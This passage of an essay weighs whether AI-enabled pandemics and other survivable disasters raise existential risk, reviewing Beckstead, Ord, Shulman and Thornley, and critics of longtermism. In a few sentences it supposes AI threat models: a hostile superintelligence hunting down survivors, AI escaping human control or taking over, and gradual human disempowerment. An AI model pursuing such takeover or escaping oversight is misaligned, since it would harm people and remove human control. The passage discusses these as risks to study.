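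Smaller disasters could raise extinction risk in a different way. Jim Terry, commenting on the essay, pointed out that a survivable disaster could directly provoke something worse. After one catastrophic use of a biological weapon, for example, another country might develop more powerful pathogens or a military AI for its defence. Terry found this moderately likely and wondered why Beckstead had not discussed it. Beckstead does mention that a disaster could reverse the decline of war between states and so lead to an extinction event later, but he had in mind a world already badly damaged. Terry's scenario could begin with an attack that killed thousands, because the danger comes from governments' frightened response.

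The First World War is a possible historical example. Colin Rust, who commented on Beckstead's essay, argued that it helped bring about or worsen both the 1918 influenza and the Second World War, and concluded that crises tend to cluster. If he is right, the first war contributed, through the second, to the development of the atomic bomb. But the claim is only that the first war made the second more likely, and Rust qualified it with "arguably". A single example chosen in hindsight also can't show how often wars or plagues end without leading to anything comparable.

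#### The exception for AI

Beckstead made an exception for AI, where he thought outright extinction might be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe. He quoted Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that enough people could survive a nuclear war or an engineered plague in stocked bunkers, but that a hostile superintelligence could search for the survivors and kill them. If so, premise 1 fails for AI disasters, and most of the risk comes from the version that kills everyone.

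This exception covers AI systems that escape human control, but it doesn't obviously cover people who use AI to start a pandemic, because it would still be hard for the pathogen to reach everyone. Beckstead thought that deliberate misuse of advanced AI was arguably more likely than extinction caused by a misaligned system, though he called this his most debatable example. So the dual focus still applies to the events most often discussed as AI mass-casualty events, if they are large enough.

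In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman said he thought technological civilization would be more likely than humanity to survive a catastrophe caused by AI, since the machines might carry on without people. Most of the long-term loss would then come from the machines' civilization being much less valuable than the one that might have existed, or from its also failing to survive.

#### Shulman on where to spend the next dollar

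Shulman broadly agreed with the essay, including its claim that the two kinds of disaster often carry comparable long-term risk. But he distinguished the total importance of a problem from the good that one more person or dollar can do. Governments and other institutions do not give extinction-level disasters extra priority for their effect on the distant future, and in 2015 there was almost no scientific literature on the most extreme outcomes, such as nuclear winter. Opportunities to reduce the extinction-level part of a risk might therefore be going unused.

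Suppose that the survivable and unsurvivable versions of a pandemic each contribute 0.1% to long-term risk, and that governments spend a billion dollars a year on the first and a million on the second. An extra million would double spending on the unsurvivable version but barely increase spending on the survivable one. Unless the unsurvivable version is far harder to address, the extra million should go to it, even though the two risks are equal.

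Beckstead answered that the pattern mostly disappeared when he looked at particular dangers. He thought engineered pandemics received very little attention at any scale, as did the use of advanced AI as a weapon or a tool of oppression. He agreed that analysts discussed nuclear winter less than other aspects of nuclear policy, but preventing one meant preventing a war between the United States and Russia, which governments and philanthropists already took seriously. Disaster shelters were the strongest example for Shulman, since they could help people survive a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone, but Beckstead's earlier research had found limited scope for adding to them. Shulman accepted these points and agreed that neglect was only one factor among several.

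The exchange is more than eleven years old, and neither man's view of who neglects which risks is a safe guide to spending now. But Shulman's distinction still holds, because even if Beckstead is right about the total risk, whether another dollar should go to preventing survivable disasters is a separate question.

### AI as a risk factor

Discussions of existential risk from AI long focused on systems at least as capable as people. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) hypothesized that existing systems could already be raising existential risk from other sources. They used Ord's concept of a risk factor, extended slightly to include anything that weakens humanity's ability to respond to a catastrophe.

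They discussed AI's effects on information security and on the balance of power among states, companies and citizens. In one causal chain they described, Western officials come to see AI as a contest with China. The sense of an arms race then makes international agreements harder to reach, discourages developers from taking safety precautions and draws money into autonomous weapons. That raises the chance of armed conflict and takes resources away from addressing other dangers. As an example of corporate power, they cited Facebook's response to a law the Australian government proposed in 2021 requiring platforms to pay for news. Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site before the two sides reached an agreement.

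Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote before today's most capable models existed, so their evidence is now mostly of historical interest. They presented causal pathways without estimating how much risk each one adds, and they deliberately left out most of AI's benefits, such as help in responding to disasters. Their paper can support the claim that AI *could* be a risk factor, but whether it is one overall also depends on those benefits.

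The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named the two kinds of pathway in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In the *decisive* type, a powerful AI system causes an existential catastrophe abruptly, typically by taking over. In the *accumulative* type, smaller disruptions caused by AI build up and weaken society's resilience until some event triggers irreversible collapse. A mass-casualty event could be one of the smaller disruptions or the event that triggers the collapse. If it were the trigger, it would look like the cause of the collapse, though a more resilient society would have absorbed it. Either preventing the event or restoring society's resilience would then prevent the collapse, which is Ord's reason for not adding risk factors together.

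Many of the causal links in these accounts involve no deaths. In the interview with Fitch, Ord's AI example was mass unemployment, which Chin also used to illustrate second-order effects. Ord thought that politicians might respond with radical new ideologies, as some did in the twentieth century. So AI may well be a serious risk factor even if AI mass-casualty events are not.

Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) come closest to explaining what a mass-casualty event would add to the risk. They distinguish a society's capacity to prevent and interrupt AI-related harm from its capacity to recover afterwards, and observe that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. A pandemic that killed many officials, doctors and engineers could therefore leave society less able both to stop the next dangerous process and to recover from it. Permanent disempowerment could instead happen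 gradually, as people hand over important decisions to AI systems and lose any realistic way of taking them back. In that case, preventing mass-casualty events would help only if fear or disorder after a disaster sped up the handover.

### Would civilization recover?

The main factual objection is that people are hard to wipe out. Luisa Rodriguez examined this in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020) and discussed her work with Wiblin and Harris in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021). Catastrophes affect some places more than others, so some populations would probably survive largely unharmed. According to a summary of the interview, her analysis suggests that as few as 300 survivors, about one person in 27 million, could restore the human population within a reasonable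 time. 80,000 Hours adds that she rejects the main accounts of how a catastrophe would kill everyone, including the one in which nuclear war causes a nuclear winter.

If Rodriguez is right, a disaster that killed most of humanity would be unlikely to lead directly to extinction, and one that killed 10 million would be far less likely to. But she did not estimate the chance that a collapse would lead to indefinite technological stagnation or an unrecoverable dystopia, which are the outcomes Beckstead's argument depends on.

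Ord, though, doubts that a smaller population would get stuck. When Wiblin and colleagues asked him about a world that could feed only a billion people, he answered that humanity was already advanced when it last numbered a billion, and that people in the new world would still know how much of today's technology worked. He accepted that this argument fails for a small enough population, since ten people could not build a spacecraft. He also noted that partial losses count in proportion, so a disaster that halved humanity's potential would be half as bad as an existential catastrophe.

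Some historical evidence supports the objection. Rust observed that historians usually credit the Black Death with improving life for survivors in Western Europe, where labour became scarce, wages rose and serfdom declined. Beckstead answered that rapid scientific and social progress had not yet begun, so the plague could not interrupt it. The more recent disasters on his list came after that progress had begun, but most killed less than 5% of the world's population. No past disaster shows whether a modern industrial society could keep functioning after losing a third of its people.

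This reply removes the comfort that people might draw from history, but it gives no reason to think that the chance of failure is 2% rather than 0.002%. If an extinction event is 50 times less likely than a survivable one, then at 0.002% the survivable disaster contributes a thousandth as much as the extinction event, and the case for a dual focus fails. Beckstead wrote that he saw "no way to rule out" a lasting effect, and that he would guess full recovery to be significantly more likely than not. Both statements are compatible with a wide range of probabilities. His mechanisms help justify a figure nearer 2%, because they show how a lasting loss could happen without anything as unlikely as the deaths of all but 300 people. But they are only plausible stories, each with several steps, and Ord's point about double catastrophes applies to those that need a second disaster during the recovery.

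For the largest disasters, it seems reasonable to take the long-term risk seriously without trusting any particular estimate of it. For a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the dispute over recovery hardly matters, because civilization would not collapse. The case for treating it as a risk factor depends almost entirely on how governments and AI developers would behave afterwards, which neither Rodriguez nor Beckstead studied.

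### What the ranking leaves open

Treating mass-casualty events as risk factors raises the priority of preventing them. If Beckstead is right, someone who cares only about the long-term future should give preventing a disaster that kills half of humanity roughly the same priority as preventing an extinction event. He opposed the view that civilization eventually recovers from anything short of extinction, which implies that such a disaster would leave the long-term future about as good as before.

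The number of deaths affects this ranking only as a rough sign of the damage to the future. If two pandemics each killed 200 million people, one mainly in the regions with the most scientific institutions and the other mainly elsewhere, Beckstead's reasoning about scientific skill implies that the first would threaten humanity's long-term potential more. He did not conclude that anyone's death matters more than anyone else's. At the start of the essay, he mentioned minimizing expected deaths as another possible aim, then set it aside to argue from the long-term aim alone. He also listed doubt about the long-term aim among the possible reasons for a dual focus.

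Ord's measure likewise includes only changes in existential risk. Someone could accept all of his and Beckstead's estimates and still think that the 200 million deaths are the main reason to prevent either pandemic.

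## The critics' charge

Someone can accept Ord's and Beckstead's estimates and still object to how writers on existential risk treat the disasters that humanity survives. Several critics do, and some have worked in the field. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2021) attacked the field's founding ideas while Cremer worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom founded and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The philosopher Émile Torres, once a visiting scholar at the Cambridge centre, published two hostile essays in 2021 and a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods criticised the field from the humanities in their book *Calamity Theory*.

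These critics make four complaints, often in the same breath:

- The field ranks survivable disasters too low.
- It values preventing them for the wrong reason.
- Its writers speak of the victims without respect.
- Its definitions build in one contested theory of value.

A critic could be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, hospital staff may be right to treat heart attacks before broken arms and still be rude to the patients with broken arms.

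### Where survivable disasters rank

Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", a set of ideas they find in the best-known works on existential risk. It combines strong longtermism, total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing) and transhumanism (which sees value in people becoming something more than human). They acknowledge that not every work that draws on the approach explicitly supports every part of it. They argue that under Bostrom's original definition of existential risk, a catastrophe gets little moral consideration unless it endangers "technological maturity", roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that humanity could achieve. In their view, this "downgrades the importance of addressing other global catastrophes".

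Torres makes the same complaint more angrily. One of the 2021 essays first ran in the magazine Aeon, and an extract appears as The Living Library's *Against longtermism*. In it Torres imagines a climate disaster that cuts the population by 75% for two thousand years. Torres writes that, on a cosmic view, this would be like a 90-year-old man having stubbed his toe when he was two.

The other essay, Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), uses a calculation by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill. They wrote that if 10^14 people are still to come, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres imagines the two philosophers in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that makes this tiny cut in extinction risk, and says they would have to toss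 a coin to choose.

The arithmetic is correct (10^14 × 10^−8 = 10^6), and many people will share Torres's discomfort with it. The stubbed toe is a less fair comparison, because it assumes that humanity fully recovers. Beckstead argued that nobody can be confident of recovery even after a loss much smaller than 75%. Someone who agreed with him would rank Torres's climate disaster among the worst possible events, for purely longtermist reasons.

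*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends longtermism against both essays. It argues that ranking one disaster above another does not mean ignoring the other, since nobody accuses a campaigner against genocide of being heartless about local murders. It adds that longtermists ask where the next person or dollar would do the most good, not how the whole world should divide its money. When the post appeared, longtermist causes received about $200 million a year, while philanthropists alone gave $5–9 billion a year to work on climate change. According to the post, almost all longtermists would want society to spend much more on climate change than it does.

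This is Shulman's distinction between the size of a problem and how much good another dollar would do, and it is a good defence of how longtermists spend their own money. It doesn't defend Bostrom's calculation, which compares the value of outcomes. By his figures, saving a billion lives would be worth less than cutting existential risk by slightly more than 1 in 10 million, even if the world spent nothing on either.

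Cremer and Kemp also think the ranking depends on knowledge that nobody has. Economists struggle to forecast a country's output a year ahead, and whether a single catastrophe can change humanity's whole course is an old, unanswered question of history. They suspect that researchers favour AI over climate change partly because it is easier to tell a seemingly complete story in which AI kills everyone, as there is less data to contradict it. They warn that a field that looks for one hazard capable of killing everybody "will end up writing science fiction".

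Since Cremer and Kemp wrote this in 2021, developers and outside testers have gathered much more evidence about what AI systems can do, but most of it concerns help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. That evidence supports the claim that AI could contribute to a mass-casualty event far better than it supports any particular extinction scenario, so it fits their view that survivable disasters deserve more of the field's attention.

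#### Their reading of Ord

Cremer and Kemp call Ord's framework "a more moderate version" of Bostrom's. They explain that Ord thinks some spending on large catastrophes is justified because these could indirectly amplify existential risk, but that he still separates direct risks from risk factors and prioritizes the direct risks. This is broadly accurate, since AI and engineered pandemics top his list and he counts both as direct risks. But it oversimplifies his estimates, because he attributes far more existential risk to great-power war, a risk factor, than to climate change as a direct risk.

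Their proposal goes further in Ord's direction. They want researchers to lower the threshold for relevance to extinction and to include more risk factors, including global catastrophes that humanity would survive. They call it naive to ask whether climate change *is* an existential risk. They think researchers should instead ask how much a given event or process would raise the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world, and through what plausible pathways.

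That is close to the question Ord tries to answer when he estimates the size of a risk factor, so a risk-factor argument can in principle meet the complaint about ranking. How far it does so in practice depends on the figures. A war between great powers moves far up the list, while a famine that doesn't destabilize governments hardly moves, however many people it kills.

### The reason for preventing them

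The remedy is in tension with another passage in the same paper. Cremer and Kemp compare three definitions of existential risk. Bostrom's refers to humanity's potential for desirable development, Ord's to its long-term potential, and a third to the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They write that all three are "fixated on future value". Under these definitions, the tragedy is the loss of what might have been and does not include the suffering or death of people who already exist.

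If that is a fault, asking how much a famine raises the risk of extinction seems to repeat it. The famine would get more attention, but only because of what it might lead to. The people who starved would figure in that reason only as a sign of how badly the famine had shaken society.

Cremer and Kemp have a partial way out, because they propose to divide the subject into four kinds of inquiry:

| Inquiry | What it studies |
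|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | What makes global catastrophes more or less likely |
| Extinction risks | What makes human extinction more or less likely, including catastrophes |
| Extinction ethics | How good or bad extinction would be on different moral views |
| Existential ethics | How good or bad different forms of society would be, now and in the distant future |

They regard risks as a subject for scientific analysis and leave the ethics to philosophy. Existing definitions mix all four, and this has practical consequences. Journalists, for example, have repeatedly reported Ord's 1 in 6 estimate as the chance of human extinction, although it also covers futures in which people survive.

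The division removes the apparent contradiction, at least for researchers. A seismologist can estimate the chance that an earthquake will cause a tsunami without thinking the tsunami is the only reason to fear the earthquake. Likewise, a researcher could estimate how much an AI-enabled pandemic would add to extinction risk without claiming that this is why the pandemic matters. On this reading, Cremer and Kemp recommend risk factors as a tool for measurement but reject them as a theory of why disasters are bad.

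A government that can fund only one programme still has to decide what matters, and Cremer and Kemp want that decision made democratically. They would have citizens' assemblies and a more varied group of scholars judge policies on existential risk before anyone carries them out. They think ordinary citizens would be very unlikely to agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a utopia in space. Voters also have a selfish reason to prevent catastrophes that might kill them.

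This is plausible for disasters at home. It is less plausible for a pandemic that would mostly kill people in other countries, because voters might give those deaths little weight. Future people cannot vote at all. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that a view is not right just because many people hold it. Their procedure might well produce decisions that respect the victims more, but it would not by itself show what the victims are owed.

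#### Tie-breakers

The best textual evidence for the complaint about reasons comes from Greaves and MacAskill. In a passage that Current Affairs quotes, they suggest that people evaluating actions can often begin by ignoring all the effects in the first hundred, or even thousand, years. Short-run effects then serve as "little more than tie-breakers". If the invented pandemic happened soon, all 10 million deaths would fall within that period.

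The sentence is a frank description of swamping, even though Greaves and MacAskill qualified it with "often" and "in the first instance" and were working out what follows from certain assumptions. They have also changed the paper's main claims since its first version in 2019.

According to a Forum reply to Torres, critics make "potential" sound like an abstraction when it refers to people. If everyone alive learned they were sterile, many would grieve for the children they had wanted, but it would also be a loss that nobody would be around later to hear music or laugh at a joke. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks longtermists care about an impersonal quantity. But it doesn't answer the concern about the victims of a pandemic, because humanity's potential consists mostly of the lives of other people, who would live later.

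#### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

Torres's most uncomfortable example comes from Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead observed that richer countries innovate more and have more productive workers, so saving a life in one of them may have larger effects on the future. He wrote that it now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country was "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal.

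According to *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Beckstead believed that the two lives had the same value in themselves. Other things are not equal, since a donation goes much further in a poor country. While writing the thesis, he was an early member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge money to effective charities, and he gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty out of an income of about $20,000 a year.

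All this shows that Beckstead does not think some people matter more than others. But the passage also shows that when the reason for saving people is their effect on the future, two people of equal final value can get different priority because one is more useful. The same reasoning would apply to the victims of a mass-casualty event, as in the case of the two pandemics that hit regions with different numbers of scientists.

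A risk-factor argument cannot answer this complaint, however large the estimated risk, because the estimate measures later effects. A higher estimate strengthens the instrumental reason for prevention but gives the direct toll no more weight. Defenders can add the direct toll as a separate reason, as the Forum writer does for climate change by listing the suffering it will soon cause alongside its long-term effects. But this added reason will rarely make a difference to someone who decides by adding up expected value.

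### How writers speak of the dead

The complaint about respect depends heavily on two phrases of Bostrom's. One is "mere ripples", from 2002. The other is from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which described a collapse of global civilization from which people might recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres quoted both in Current Affairs and concluded that longtermists "trivialize past atrocities" and excuse themselves from taking future ones seriously.

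Defenders answer that Torres quotes selectively, and they have a good case about the second phrase. As the Forum reply notes, Bostrom goes on to say in the next sentence that an existential catastrophe differs in kind from a collapse of civilization, but that in our moral attitudes "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". Without that sentence, he seems indifferent to such a collapse.

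The missing sentence doesn't settle everything, because it is about attitudes, comes with a "perhaps", and does not affect the priority Bostrom gives to existential risk when he compares ways of doing good. The phrase also still plays on Neil Armstrong's words on the moon, and someone whose family had died in a massacre might reasonably dislike the joke whatever came after it.

The charge of selective quotation is weaker for "mere ripples". Torres's essay kept Bostrom's opening acknowledgement that such events are tragic for the people affected. Torres's short book also included Bostrom's next sentence, which makes the factual claims about suffering and humanity's long-term fate. In another text, Bostrom put the image after the claim about humanity's fate, which suggests he meant it to sum up that claim. Readers can accept this and still think ripples are a poor image for the Holocaust, which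 took place during one of the wars on his list.

A third omission matters more to the substance. Current Affairs quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three, and four", but omits "for standard utilitarians" from the start of his sentence. This makes a claim about what one moral theory implies look like Bostrom's own recommendation. According to the Forum reply, he is not even a consequentialist (someone who judges actions only by their results).

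Some objections to Bostrom's language come from people sympathetic to this way of thinking. In a 2013 paper he warned against "frittering" scarce altruism away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher and one of the best-known advocates of effective altruism, agrees that donors should compare the good that different projects do, but he called this "harsh language" for describing giving to the global poor.

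In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book, Schuster and Woods make a related criticism of a world population chart in Bostrom's 2013 paper. Its caption says the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". They grant that he is not denying anyone's suffering, but object that he turns "humanity" into a data point and draws no lesson from these events except that the total kept rising. A population curve can't show who died, and it can keep rising while a whole people disappears.

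The escalation argument does not require this tone, so writers who make the argument can meet the complaint by writing with more care. The term "risk factor" does not help much, however. Doctors call smoking a risk factor because of the diseases it can cause. Calling a war that kills fifty million people a risk factor is accurate in Ord's sense, but it describes the war in terms of something else it might lead to.

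### What the definitions leave out

Schuster and Woods have a deeper objection to the word "existential". Bostrom's 2002 paper sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. He gave genocide as an example of a risk that is *terminal* but *local*, and noted that it had annihilated several Native American nations. Since humanity as a whole survived, no genocide so far counts as an existential catastrophe in his scheme.

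The critics give several reasons for rejecting this. People who commit genocide try to eliminate some ways of being human for good, which arguably fits Bostrom's own clause about permanently curtailing humanity's potential. The capacity for genocide also threatens everyone. The critics complain, too, that the bar is so high that nothing in recorded history has reached it, and that if something did, nobody would be left to confirm it. They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who observes that many Indigenous peoples have already lived through what others fear from the climate crisis, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration.

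The weakest objection is that the bar is too high. A category can be useful before anything falls into it, and Bostrom's covers some outcomes with survivors, such as a dictatorship that never ends. The objection about permanence is stronger. When a people is destroyed, its language and way of life may be lost forever, and calling the event "endurable" overlooks those who did not survive it. A defender could say that the loss, though permanent, is too small a part of humanity's potential to count as drastic. That reply is consistent with Ord's view that partial losses count in proportion, but his view puts genocide near the bottom of a scale with extinction at the top, and Schuster and Woods object to using that scale at all.

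Schuster and Woods also argue that researchers on existential risk have largely neglected work on genocide, including what Indigenous writers have said about surviving it. Bostrom complained in 2013 that a search of an academic database found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. When Schuster and Woods searched the same database in March 2020, they found 7,166 papers on genocide. Anyone who wants to prevent the deliberate killing of millions, with or without AI, has good reason to read this work, whether or not genocide counts as an existential catastrophe.

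#### One theory of value

Cremer and Kemp think the definitions contain total utilitarianism. If failing to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe, they argue, then a world in which people lived in peace and equality for a billion years without major technological progress would be in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. They doubt that many people would agree, and cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism. Only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*, Torres (2022) brings a similar charge against MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which Torres says treats the universe as better the more happy people it contains.

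Bostrom would dispute the premise, since he claims that "many theories of value" give enormous weight to small reductions in existential risk. Cremer and Kemp reply that duties to future generations, or concern for civilization's virtues, explain why someone would want to prevent extinction but not why nearly all value should lie in the distant future.

Some defenders of longtermism concede much of this about Bostrom's early papers but argue that it does not apply to Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, without saying what that potential is. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", an unhurried collective discussion of what to do with its future. If people then decided never to leave Earth or alter their bodies, that would be one use of their potential, not a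 catastrophe. He also draws on other moral traditions, including ones that stress obligations to past generations, so readers need not be utilitarians to accept his argument.

Cremer and Kemp think Ord's definition only partly avoids relying on contested values. Nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is, yet Ord postpones that discussion until the threats have been dealt with. His own preferences still show, they argue, as when the last chapter of his book dwells admiringly on expansion into space. Choices about safety also force people to take sides before then. A transhumanist may see danger in slowing technology down, while someone else may see it in speeding technology up. Bostrom's definition at least lets the reader see what he values.

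Ord answers the charge that longtermists must want a universe full of computer minds, but he has not found a neutral definition of existential catastrophe. There may not be one, since any list of ruined futures reflects some view about which futures are good. Any disagreement about what counts as existential carries over to what counts as a risk factor.

Narrowing the term to extinction would remove most of that disagreement, because Cremer and Kemp expect almost everyone to agree that extinction is bad. But people who agree on that can still disagree about how bad it is. If only people alive today count, the extinction risk added by the hypothetical pandemic would kill fewer people in expectation than the pandemic itself. A defender has to count people who do not yet exist for the later risk to outweigh the direct toll many times over, and how much weight those people deserve is part of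 the theory that the critics contest.

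## The case that the deaths are reason enough

The shortest argument for preventing an AI-enabled pandemic doesn't involve extinction. The pandemic would kill people who want to go on living, and stopping it would cost less than their lives are worth. A government needs numbers to act on this argument, because it already funds many other ways of saving lives and can't fund them all.

The most detailed numbers come from *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman, the researcher who debated with Beckstead, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Both are sympathetic to longtermism, but they think the usual longtermist argument is a bad basis for public policy. Many citizens do not believe that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, and anyone who does believe it should be willing to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive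 now for tiny reductions in risk. So they leave future generations out and ask what the United States should spend to protect its own citizens.

### The cost-benefit argument

Shulman and Thornley define a *global catastrophe* as an event that kills at least five billion people. Nothing like that has ever happened, so they rely on published estimates, mainly Ord's. The estimated risks over the next hundred years are 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or 17%. Assuming a constant rate, that is 1.85% per decade. Since the world will have fewer than nine billion people until 2035, each person would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such an event. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times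 the risk of dying in a car accident.

The 17% combines estimates for different kinds of events. Ord's 10% for AI includes existential catastrophes in which billions of people live on without control of their future. His 3% for pandemics leaves out those that could kill five billion people without being existential. The nuclear figure depends on smoke from burning cities ruining harvests for years, which some scientists doubt. Excluding AI, the total is about 8%. But the benefit that Shulman and Thornley calculate depends more on how far a government could lower the risk than on how high the risk is.

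They propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, better laboratory safety, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion. The items they list add up to about $320 billion, including about $300 billion for pandemic precautions and at most $10 billion for AI. They claim the programme would cut the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

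To put a price on that, they use the *value of a statistical life*, which US agencies derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If people will pay $700 each to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them will together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and its lowest was about $7 million. With the lowest figure, the sum is:

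0.1% × 5/9 ≈ 0.055% off each American's risk of death

0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives saved in expectation

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

Economists usually value later benefits less than immediate ones. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion, comfortably more than the cost. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans already alive, so even selfish voters should want the programme.

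The result depends on the estimate of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like this one and claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, the $11.8 million value and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. With the cautious inputs, the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, which leaves little room for 0.1 to be an overestimate.

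### Ten million deaths instead of five billion

The hypothetical pandemic kills 10 million people, one five-hundredth of Shulman and Thornley's minimum death toll. If the benefit of prevention is proportional to the number of deaths, lowering the chance of this pandemic by 0.1 percentage points is worth only about $1.3 billion to Americans. If the programme removes the same share of each risk, such pandemics would have to happen 500 times as often as the larger catastrophe to justify the same spending. Given a 1.85% risk of the larger catastrophe, that is an average of more than nine pandemics per decade.

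The table shows how much the probability would have to drop for the benefits to cover the $400 billion cost. It keeps the cautious inputs and assumes that deaths are spread evenly across the world.

| Event | Lives counted | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Cut needed to cover $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion deaths | Americans only | $646 billion | 0.06 points |
| 10 million deaths | Americans only | $1.3 billion | 31 points |
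| 10 million deaths | Everyone | $36 billion | 1.1 points |

So the argument does not carry over if the government counts only American deaths. It looks much stronger if the government counts everyone, though the last row is generous in valuing every life at the American figure. Valuing lives by what people will pay gives lower figures for poorer people, which is uncomfortably close to Beckstead's remark about saving lives in rich countries. Shulman and Thornley think there is a case for counting foreigners, and point out that the Biden administration did so when it estimated the harm from carbon emissions.

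In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley make a separate argument about pandemics that doesn't depend on an unprecedented disaster. One estimate put the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which makes the annual chance about 1%, and Shulman and Thornley think their measures could easily cut it by a fifth. The measures cost about $30 billion a year, so they pass a cost-benefit test.

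This is the best evidence that the case extends to events of roughly 10 million deaths, but it counts more than the deaths. The $16 trillion estimate used a projection of 625,000 American deaths, which at $11.8 million each would account for less than half of the total. But the confirmed American toll later passed 1.2 million. Valuing those deaths at $11.8 million each and ignoring every other loss gives a benefit of about $28 billion a year for the same cut in risk, which almost covers the cost of the measures.

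The COVID calculation relies on pandemics being fairly frequent, whatever causes them, and vaccines and early detection would also help against an AI-enabled pandemic. Precautions aimed at AI itself have no similar historical record to support them, but they are much cheaper. The $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a 10-million-death event over the decade by about 0.8 percentage points, counting only American deaths, or about 0.03 points, counting deaths worldwide. Nobody knows whether it would, but a 0.03-point reduction is a modest goal for a decade of safety work.

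### Why longtermists should settle for this

Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to campaign for a catastrophe policy based on cost-benefit analysis and to go no further. A government that took strong longtermism seriously might pay researchers to abandon slightly dangerous fields, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for this, and voters would vote that government out.

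They also think longtermists would lose little by accepting the more modest policy, because the best ways of reducing existential risk already pass the cost-benefit test, and further measures partly duplicate them. In their example, a dangerous engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading beyond a thousand people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and wastewater monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other cuts it by only another 0.25.

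The advice covers private lobbying as well as public argument. Longtermists should respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and people who fear that longtermists would sacrifice the present for the future may shut them out of politics. A public commitment could calm that fear if people believed it. But someone who thinks 10^16 lives are at stake has a strong reason to break the commitment whenever that would help, and voters know this. That is probably why Shulman and Thornley also want the standard written into executive orders and law.

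### Baum on doing without the far future

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, accepts in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (2015) that the far future matters enormously, but doubts that many people will act on it. In one study he cites, people discounted lives saved a hundred years from now by 8% a year. At that rate, one life saved today is worth about 2,200 lives saved then.

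He therefore went through the known threats to see how many could strike soon. Almost all could, except for a few astronomical events, such as the slow warming of the Sun, and any trouble from sending messages to distant aliens. Precautions against the rest would therefore also protect people now alive. Many precautions bring unrelated benefits too, and people can build them into work they already do, as town planners do when they allow for hurricane floods. Baum concluded that one or both of these reasons could motivate most precautions, covering most of the total threat.

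Baum was writing about catastrophes large enough to change humanity's long-term course, but his point about timing applies at least as well to smaller ones, which are more likely to happen soon. His point about side benefits gives less support to the case that the deaths are reason enough. Someone who cuts pollution to save money does some good without thinking of the victims, so people's willingness to take a precaution for other reasons does not show that the deaths are the reason to take it.

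Baum thought that some costly actions might need the far-future argument, including advanced refuges, giving up a technology entirely, and aggressive quarantine. The quarantine example now looks doubtful, because many governments ordered strict lockdowns in 2020 to protect living people, although Baum may have had harsher measures in mind.

### Whether only harm to actual people counts

Shulman and Thornley add up the dollar value of lives. People who dislike that method can reach a similar conclusion from the claim that an outcome can be bad, or an act wrong, only because of what happens to people who do or will exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this idea is that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

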